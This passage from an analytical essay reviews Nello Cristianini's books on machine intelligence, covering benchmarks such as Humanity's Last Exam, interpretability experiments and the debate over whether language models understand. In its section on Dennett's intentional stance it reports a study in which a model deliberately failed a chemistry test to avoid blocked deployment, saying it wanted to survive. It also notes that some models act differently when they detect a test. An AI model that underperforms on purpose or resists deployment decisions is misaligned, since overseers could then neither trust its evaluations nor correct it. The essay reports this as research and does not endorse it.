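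Kaiming He's team warned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The contest did not test whether entrants could count the objects, tell which was behind which, or name something outside the list. Cristianini, quoted by Bonasera, makes a similar point about narrow AI, saying that such agents perform extremely well "at the cost of becoming extremely specialised".

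The book's medical example is closer to a decision that matters. In 2020 a study in *Nature* compared an AI system with the original readings of breast-cancer screening scans. The system's false-alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower in the American data and 1.2 points lower in the British data, and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 and 2.7 points lower. It also did better than all six radiologists in a separate comparison. The researchers used old scans with known outcomes, so these numbers don't measure what happens when doctors use the system in a clinic.

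AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, fits the story of machines overtaking humans less well. It competed with other research groups' software, and no person could do the job by eye.

### From one task to all of them

Success at narrow tasks, however many, does not amount to AGI. The second part of *Sovrumano* describes a contest between evaluators, who invent harder tests, and trainers, who prepare machines to pass them. Cristianini told Feltri that this testing is becoming a science, a "machine psychometrics" with objective, repeatable measurements that can also be made on people.

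The measurements may be repeatable, but they are a less certain guide to general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can estimate someone's general ability from a sample of tasks. Machines need not have the same pattern of strengths. GPT-4 passed a bar exam but ranked near the bottom in programming contests. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it fundamentally misleading to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. That seems too strong, since such a test does measure whether a machine can do the tasks it contains, but it is a mistake to assume that the machine can also do whatever a person with the same score can do.

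Averages can also hide a task that a machine cannot do. A machine that scores 100 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth averages 90, while a person who scores 80 on all ten averages 80. The machine has the higher average, but only the person can do all ten tasks, as the book's definition of AGI requires.

Cristianini sees two routes to AGI. One is the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of current models will become more generally intelligent without any change in design. Companies have bet billions of dollars on it. The other is to make machines reason in explicit steps. He told Feltri in March 2025 that both might work, perhaps in combination, and that this was a matter of engineering, not of opinion or speculation. Building the machine would settle the question, but until then any claim that a route will work is a forecast.

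Cristianini did not give Feltri a date or a probability for AGI, but he placed the field at the third of OpenAI's five stages, agents that can search the web or pay a bill in pursuit of a goal. The stages run from machines that converse to machines that reason, act on their own, innovate and work together as whole organisations.

### What lies beyond people

A superintelligence could surpass people by doing what they already do better, or by doing things they cannot think of. The third part of the book is mainly about the second possibility. It starts from the premise that every intelligence has limits, so there are always things that one intelligence cannot do and another can. Cristianini's cat does not understand quantum mechanics, but she hears the postman coming before Cristianini does and sees mice at the far end of the garden. Some machines already detect wavelengths that people can't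 see, and others detect wi-fi networks.

The cat's hearing and the machine's extra wavelengths are sensory differences, which people can make up for with instruments. Quantum mechanics is the better illustration because no instrument would help the cat, who cannot form the question. It is much less clear whether anything is beyond people in the way quantum mechanics is beyond a cat, because people can write things down, divide a long argument into short steps and check them one at a time.

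*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances in AI a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Even where such work is beyond any unaided mathematician, people posed the problem and can verify the answer. If people couldn't conceive of a task, they would have nothing to verify. They might notice that a machine kept achieving its goal but have no idea how. Cristianini's definition of intelligence, which lets an engineer score a machine's success in new situations, would then work only if somebody could at least recognise the goal.

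Cristianini's 2023 claim that no intelligence can work on every problem in every environment is compatible with a superintelligence that could do everything people can do and more, as long as some tasks remained beyond it. Donghi recognises this premise from *The Shortcut*, but *Sovrumano* uses it differently, as a reason to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. The premise does not show that anyone can build a machine that does so.

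A remark Cristianini made to Feltri is harder to reconcile with the book's definitions. He spoke of a "residue" of things that people can do and machines never will, and urged people to identify it now because their identity and their jobs depend on it. He didn't say what it contains. If it includes any cognitive task, AGI and superintelligence are both impossible by his own definitions. If it includes only things like enjoying strawberries, both remain possible, but it is unclear how many jobs the residue would protect. Cristianini also said that anyone who thinks people are unbeatable should explain why, and by the same standard he should explain why machines will never do the things in the residue.

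### The last exam and the first

The book closes with Humanity's Last Exam, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI began in late 2024. They wanted the hardest questions anyone could devise, with answers not already on the web. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions. The tasks include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and working out how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird.

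According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's organisers removed any question that an AI system answered correctly in testing. The low early scores were therefore partly due to the exam's design. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent, while GPT-5 later reached 25.3 per cent, according to the short overview *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 44.3 per cent in the Scale AI table that the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are best read as a minimum for late 2026.

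A perfect score may not be possible. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The organisers have since launched a version that they update regularly.

The exam appears in the part of the book on superintelligence, but it tests knowledge that human experts already have. The publisher promises that machines will tackle areas "inaccessible even to our best experts", yet an expert wrote each question and supplied the answer. A machine that passed would know more than any single person, since nobody reads Palmyrene and also knows hummingbird anatomy at that level, but passing would not take it beyond what people collectively know. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports experts' warnings that a high score would not mean that AGI had arrived.

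Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead built an exam of 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and in every group they could succeed at least once in four attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related questions, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent.

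Some drop is inevitable, because a model that has a 97 per cent chance of getting each of four questions right, with independent errors, will get all four right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). That may be good enough for a quiz, but an agent that pays bills has to get every step right, and a person who depends on it will care more about its worst performance than its best.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about images that people find easy to answer, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's First Exam* used questions on which a failure would be surprising, so its results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. But they undermine the use of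 ImageNet as evidence that machines now see better than people. Moravec's observation still holds in part, since the best general models had trouble with the mugs eleven years after machines overtook people at labelling photographs.

### Fear, prudence and control

The publisher's summary of the English edition, *Superhuman* (2027), mentions "the fear of being surpassed", and one chapter is called "Reluctance and vertigo". Cristianini himself sounds calmer. In August 2024 he told Capocci (2024), in *Sfide di intelligenza artificiale*, that people would need some years to learn to control the technology and should be prudent in the meantime. In March 2025 he told Feltri that researchers should approach a machine more intelligent than people with scientific detachment, and work out how to measure, detect, build, control and contain it.

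"Contain" implies stronger control than the licences and inspections Cristianini had recommended in 2023, and it suits a different problem. An inspector can check whether a recommender harms teenagers because the inspector knows what that harm looks like, but inspection would be much harder if a machine worked in a domain that people did not understand. Cristianini expects machines to collect their own data through robots and cars, and he expects that people will then be unable to see everything the machines learn. He did not tell Feltri how containment would work.

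He was more specific about jobs, saying that translators have already felt the effects and that radiologists, software engineers, teachers, journalists and doctors may be next. He compared the change to the steam engine, which drew workers into cities and created a proletariat, eventually leading to socialism and revolutions. He described competition between companies mainly as the force behind rising scores, and did not call the race itself a danger. He also mentioned benefits, such as free translation among some 200 languages, and wanted AI to use less energy.

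### Who owns the winner?

Bonasera, a historian of political thought at the University of Turin, thinks these subjects deserve far more room than the books give them. He complains that by constantly comparing human and machine abilities, Cristianini turns the history of AI into a race past one technical barrier after another. Politics then comes up only when a machine behaves in a way that nobody understands and somebody has to regain control. Bonasera would rather ask how algorithms change the conditions in which millions of people work, and where public money and private capital go. A machine that learns from social data also tends to reproduce the society the data came from, even when it works as intended.

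The best reply comes from the ninth chapter of *The Shortcut*, which defines a social machine as a system in which people carry out narrow tasks and a rigid infrastructure, usually digital, controls how they interact. Cristianini's example is the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score points by typing the same word. They play for fun, and their matching words become labels that teach a computer to recognise images. The chapter thus describes how a system can put people to work for a purpose they did not choose, and Bonasera builds on this account.

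Bonasera also links it to neoliberalism, because Cristianini compares the social machine to Adam Smith's invisible hand and because words such as "adaptation" and "environment" appear in both. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence, since biologists used those words long before either. Bonasera grants that the history of AI cannot be reduced to that of neoliberalism.

Cristianini could also answer that nobody can tell whose job is at risk without measuring what machines can do. But a score does not determine who loses work, who owns the machine or who receives the savings, and *Sovrumano* has little to offer on those questions. ImageNet's makers, for example, relied on crowdsourced workers to label more than 14 million photographs, and AlexNet learned from a portion of them. The book describes a contest between the machine and Karpathy, but the machine's skill came from the labour of thousands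 of other people.

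## Forma mentis and the dispute over whether models understand

*Forma mentis*, which Il Mulino published in 2026, is about researchers who look inside language models for the kind of world model that *Machina Sapiens* proposed. The title is Latin for a way of thinking, and the subtitle translates as "the race to decipher the thoughts of machines".

Donghi quotes Cristianini as saying that people must get used to intelligences of another nature, "not parrots, but not persons either". The parrot comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. Cristianini thinks the label doesn't fit and wants scientists to study machines as ethologists study animals. Many critics still see a language model as a statistical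 text machine and think that talk of understanding misleads the public.

### A step called Texas

One of the book's main examples comes from Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin" when given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

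Single neurons are little help because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second program to describe the network's activity as a sum of recognisable parts. In simplified form, if x is the list of numbers at one point in the network, then x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern spread over many neurons, fᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

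Features for Texas became active on the Dallas sentence, although it does not contain the word "Texas". Together with features for capital cities, they raised the probability of "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, without changing the sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento", and with the features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta".

The correct answer alone would be weak evidence of reasoning. Dallas and Austin must appear together in many training texts, so a memorised link between them would produce the same word. The Texas features are better evidence, but they could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. The swap rules this out, because it changed the answer. If Claude had relied only on a link from Dallas to Austin, it would still have said "Austin". If the swap had merely damaged the network, there would be no reason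 to expect the capital of California as the answer.

The paper also contains evidence for the critics. Claude uses a memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, it captured a fraction of the computation and did not explain how the network selects which earlier words to attend to. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in impressive findings about Claude, though it has released tools that let outsiders repeat the Dallas test on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The experiment shows that a language model can reach an answer through an idea absent from the question, but not how often models do so.

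Other features respond to the same idea in different forms. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and for opposites became active, while other features determined the language of the answer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly, Marcus and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had extracted the features using only text. Cristianini says that such neurons respond "not to the form of the stimulus but to its meaning".

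The feature probably reflects a statistical association, as a critic could object, because captions and translations bring these words and pictures together in the training data. But that explains how the network acquired the feature, which can still work as a concept.

The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one route to estimate the answer and another to find its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The internal method differs from the one people learn at school, which fits Cristianini's idea of a different kind of mind. But the explanation looks like an imitation of what people write about addition, as the parrot theory would predict.

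### Boards and streets

The central chapters of *Forma mentis* describe networks that form an internal map of a board when trained only on sequences of moves. The best-known experiment used Othello, a game in which players flip the discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on about 20 million games, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to copy.

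After training, only 0.01 per cent of the network's predicted moves were illegal. When the researchers chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, which memorised games cannot explain. A separate program could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent.

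The researchers then altered that activity to represent the board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar internal representation of the board in a network trained on chess games.

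Othello has a few strict rules, and the network saw millions of games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues, reports less success with a task closer to ordinary life. They trained Transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the networks almost always gave valid directions. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that do not exist. Closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. Near-perfect output can therefore come from a badly wrong map, which is a good reason to look inside a model before saying that it understands its subject.

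### A line called sunny

*Forma mentis* also describes the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, held on Australia's Sunshine Coast. One problem introduced a new term, calling a line "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a whole number n of at least 3, n different lines had to cover every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. Contestants had to find how many of those lines could be sunny.

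The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the value of n. The points form a triangle with 3(n − 1) points along its edges. A line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of those edge points, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is too few when n is greater than 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

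In Cristianini's view, the machines that solved this problem had to understand a new concept and use it in an abstract proof. The new word, "sunny", is easier to handle than it sounds, because a solver can replace it with its definition. The proof is harder, because older problems can supply methods but not the solution. AI has since moved on to research mathematics, including the formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Kelly and colleagues mention.

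### The case for the text machine

In May 2026 a group of Italian academics published an open letter calling for a "realistic vision" of AI. One of its promoters was Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Members of a mailing list run by Nexa, a research centre in Turin, quoted and disputed the letter in the thread *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*. The letter accepts that models are very powerful at reorganising information already in their data, but says they do not build models of the world the way people do, lack direct access to the world, and cannot independently check their output. It warns that people will treat fluent language as proof of knowledge.

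Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc make a fuller case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They describe a language model as a walk through a vast graph of possible transitions between words. In their view, it has no beliefs it could test, and it differs from a person in seven respects, including experience, causal reasoning and awareness of its own uncertainty. They call the result "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. A model may give the same verdict as a person, but it cannot check that verdict by observation as the person can.

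The best argument that text alone is not enough for understanding is an older one, from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

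The octopus sees only two people's messages, while a modern model is trained on a large part of everything people have written, including a good deal about bears and sticks. Many current models also learn from images. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what words refer to than as a prediction of what a model will fail to do.

### Does compression exclude understanding?

On 12 May, Attardi (2026) sent the Nexa list a link to a newspaper article about *Forma mentis*. The reply from Giacomo Tesio, a programmer, was the sharpest attack on Cristianini. Tesio argued that language models are archives of text compressed with loss, as a JPEG file is a compressed photograph with some detail missing. In his account, a prompt decompresses an approximation of the nearest part of the archive. When the result differs from the facts, he saw no need to say that the machine is hallucinating,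 because the archive has reproduced a pattern that was common in the original texts. He invoked Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation.

Tesio is right that prediction and compression are closely related. If a model gives a word probability p, the training penalty is −log₂ p, which is also the number of bits an ideal compressor needs to encode that word. Models also store some texts. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

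But a model can store only a tiny part of its training text. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, so this one would be able to store 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.006 per cent of the text. To predict the rest well, it has to rely on regularities in the text.

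Compression is compatible with understanding but does not guarantee it. A ZIP file compresses text, but nobody would say that it understands the text. The difference depends on what the compressor has kept. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries. The shortest way to compress it is to keep the rule for addition, which also gives the right answer for four-digit numbers that were never in the table.

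Delétang, Ruoss, Duquenne and colleagues (2023) tested this connection in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to 43 per cent of their size. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58 per cent. The comparison favours Chinchilla because it leaves out the size of the model. Even so, it shows that the model can exploit regularities in data quite unlike its training text, which is hard to explain if it is only an archive of that text.

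Occam's razor helps choose between explanations that cover the same facts. Tesio's archive does not explain why changing Texas to California produces "Sacramento", or why a network predicts correct moves for an Othello position that no game can reach. If he widened "archive" to include concepts and rules that the network has extracted from the text, it would explain these results but would no longer contradict Cristianini.

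### By function or by likeness

Attardi, an Italian computer scientist known for work on language processing, refused to sign the open letter. He answered the claim that models do not understand in the human sense by saying that nobody knows what such understanding is, so it makes little sense to say that a machine lacks it. He added that the question is irrelevant, because what matters is whether the machine can do the tasks people give it.

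The first reply goes too far. Doctors could tell the living from the dead long before anyone could define life, and people can recognise some failures to understand without a theory of understanding. The second reply is close to Cristianini's definition of intelligence, which depends on what an agent can do in new situations. But the taxi networks did their task almost perfectly until a few streets closed, so someone who has to rely on a machine in unfamiliar conditions has a practical reason to care how it gets its answers.

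Attardi added that scientific texts describe physics and chemistry and literature describes human experience, which gives models a rich enough basis for understanding the structure of the world. Nardelli answered that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, and that someone who has read every novel but never felt love or sadness understands nothing of the world. The hurricane analogy works better for grief than for proofs, where it is poor because a simulated proof of a theorem is a proof. Nardelli was willing to make an exception for mathematics, but thought that in the rest of science the final test is reality.

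He also asked for broad and reproducible experimental evidence, and Tesio asked Attardi for a couple of reproducible examples of results that go beyond reorganising the data. The request is fair, and the Othello experiment meets it, at least for a small network and a simple game. It is less clear that any experiment could satisfy Tesio about meaning. In Nexa's discussion he defined information as a subjective experience of thought that one mind can communicate to another. By that definition, a model's output has no meaning and its internal activity contains nothing to interpret, because no mind is trying to express anything through it. If the definition is right, the Texas features are irrelevant however well they work.

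In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci gives a different reason for discounting what researchers find inside models. People attribute intelligence to one another because they have no better explanation of what others do. Language models, however, are built systems that work on a known principle, the statistical prediction of the next token. Although they are complex, their behavior can be explained without attributing intelligence to them.

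This confuses the training goal with what training produces. Biologists know the principle of natural selection, but they still had to experiment on bats to discover that bats navigate by echo. Similarly, we cannot tell from the goal of predicting the next token whether a network will go from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. Vannacci is right, however, that a working explanation of the mechanism might make the word "intelligence" unnecessary.

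The media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, quoted in Quaderni d'Altri Tempi, says that AI is not intelligent at all and calls it an instrument that can perceive patterns beyond the reach of the human mind. Cristianini could accept most of that description and still call the instrument intelligent, because he does not require intelligence to be humanlike.

### Beliefs without consciousness

Cristianini uses an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to avoid a similar quarrel about whether a machine really believes or wants anything. In Dennett's example, someone could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He claimed only that people can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires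 to it, not that it really has them.

*Forma mentis* applies this to newer and more worrying behaviour. Many models now write private notes before they answer, which Cristianini calls an inner monologue. In a 2025 study, OpenAI tested a model that had read that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment. The model wrote that it wanted to survive and therefore had to fail on purpose. An engineer who attributes that goal to the model can predict that it will give wrong answers, which would be very hard to do from a list of its parameters. The prediction is useful even though the words may only echo the many stories in which machines fight for survival.

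This also limits how far Dennett's intentional stance can help Cristianini. The stance helps him to predict and control machines, but it depends on behaviour alone, so it would apply equally to a machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981 to show that good conversation does not prove intelligence. To distinguish a model from Block's table and support his claim that models understand, Cristianini needs the experiments on features, which provide evidence from inside the network.

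Cristianini also does not need to show that machines are conscious. In the prologue he sets consciousness aside as another dimension, "perhaps unreachable", and he considers it almost certain that Claude has none. Tesio cannot separate understanding from consciousness, because he defines meaning as something a mind experiences.

Cristianini's machine ethology follows from his earlier point that a description of cells does not explain how people behave. He now cites the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that psychology is not applied biology and biology is not applied chemistry. Cristianini recommends studying machines at the large scale, partly by talking to them. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had proposed a similar science of "machine behaviour" in *Nature* in 2019.

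Language models are harder to study than animals in one respect, because they can learn about tests from their training text, and some behave differently when they detect one. Cristianini compares this to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Observing a machine from outside will therefore miss some of what it does, which is another reason to examine its internal activity.

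### What could change their minds

A harder version of the Dallas experiment would test Cristianini's view. Researchers could choose several thousand questions at random, announce in advance which internal changes should produce which answers, and publish every failure. If Claude has a concept of Texas, replacing it with California should also change Claude's answers about the state's largest city, neighbours and coastline. If the swaps worked only for capitals, or for a small share of questions, the features would look more like separate memorised links, and Cristianini would have much less reason to say that they respond to meaning.

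The open letter's claim that models only reorganise what is in their data can also be tested. Researchers could invent a small world with unfamiliar rules, describe it to a model and ask about situations that the description leaves out. The best model to use would be one whose training text is all public, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, because researchers could check that the text contains nothing like the test questions. Correct answers would count against the claim, especially if altering the model's internal map changed its answers in the expected way.

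Neither experiment matters much to Attardi, who cares whether the machine can do the job and would change his mind if it failed at useful tasks. Tesio's definition requires subjective experience, which no measurement of a machine's behaviour or internal activity would show, so no result of this kind could change his mind.
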